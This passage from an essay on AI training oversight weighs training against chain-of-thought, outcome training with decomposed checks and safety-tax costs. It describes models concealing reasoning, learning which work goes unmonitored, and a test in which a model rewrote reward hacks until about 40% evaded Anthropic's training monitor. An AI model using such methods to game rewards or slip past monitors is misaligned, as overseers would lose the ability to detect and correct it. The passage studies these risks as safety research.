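Both companies described these technical failures as accidents, so the failures are poor evidence that competition makes developers deliberately abandon a restraint. They do suggest that the restraint had a low priority, and a company in a hurry can neglect a restraint without deciding to drop it. Redwood estimated that Anthropic could have built a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training tasks in a couple of person-weeks. It also noted that Anthropic's case that the model was safe did not rely much on readable reasoning.

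Even perfect compliance might not have kept the reasoning informative. Rewarding a model's final answers can also change how it reasons, and a new model trained on the outputs of an older one that conceals its reasoning may learn to do the same. Redwood therefore thought it would be a mistake to focus too much on direct training against reasoning.

The restraint also requires developers to give up much less than amplification would. A developer who leaves the reasoning alone can still train on outcomes, with the same model and tasks, and gets a useful way to find faults in its systems. Amplification would replace the main training signal. A better test of premise 4 would be a safety measure that visibly lost a company customers while a rival did without it. The conduct of DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic supports a weaker version of the premise, that developers make small sacrifices for something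 they value, and do not always take enough care to get it.

### Outcome training with decomposed checks

Developers could train a model mainly on outcomes and reserve decomposed checks for work where a mistake would be especially serious. For example, a planner could review a transit design by breaking the review into subquestions.

*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues that expensive, specialised agents could handle only the tasks that carry a risk of catastrophe, which it puts at under 1% of all tasks. If 1% of tasks cost ten times as much as usual, the average cost rises by 9%, which is within the gap Christiano thought society could probably handle. If those tasks cost 100 times as much, the average nearly doubles.

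Somebody also has to identify the dangerous tasks. If 10,000 out of a million tasks were dangerous, a filter that recognised 95% of them would let 500 through without the extra check. Redwood warns that systems for controlling AI are roughly as strong as their weakest point, and that a capable model might learn which work nobody monitors. Many tasks that look safe individually could also cause harm together, such as a series of slightly biased passenger forecasts.

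Developers would have to decide whether to use the checks for training too, at the risk of teaching the model to evade them. In Anthropic's tests, its training monitor detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough for them to count as severe issues. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples that the monitor reliably caught. After one attempt, all of them still counted as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% fell below that threshold. Training directly against a check could create similar pressure, with far more attempts.

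Anthropic therefore avoids training directly on its monitors' verdicts. When a monitor finds a problem, the company tries to correct the cause, such as a faulty reward, and it keeps its outer layer of monitoring separate from training as a test. Planners could likewise avoid training directly on the results of a decomposed review of transit designs. They could no longer use the review to teach the model their judgement, which was much of the purpose of amplification, but the model would find the review harder to game.

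In this kind of mixed system, the argument from the bitter lesson applies only to the checking, where a learned grader might do better than people's subquestions. Outcome training supplies the ability, so the system does not need amplification to produce the strongest model. Premise 4 also matters less, because a city about to spend billions on tunnels can easily afford a thousand times the usual computation for one review.

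Ought hoped that most systems would be built largely from understandable parts, with only a little training on outcomes. It also expected that trouble with early advanced AI would persuade people to switch to process supervision for the most important uses, provided researchers had already learned how to make it work. A developer that had never practised dividing and checking difficult work would not have the method ready when it was needed.
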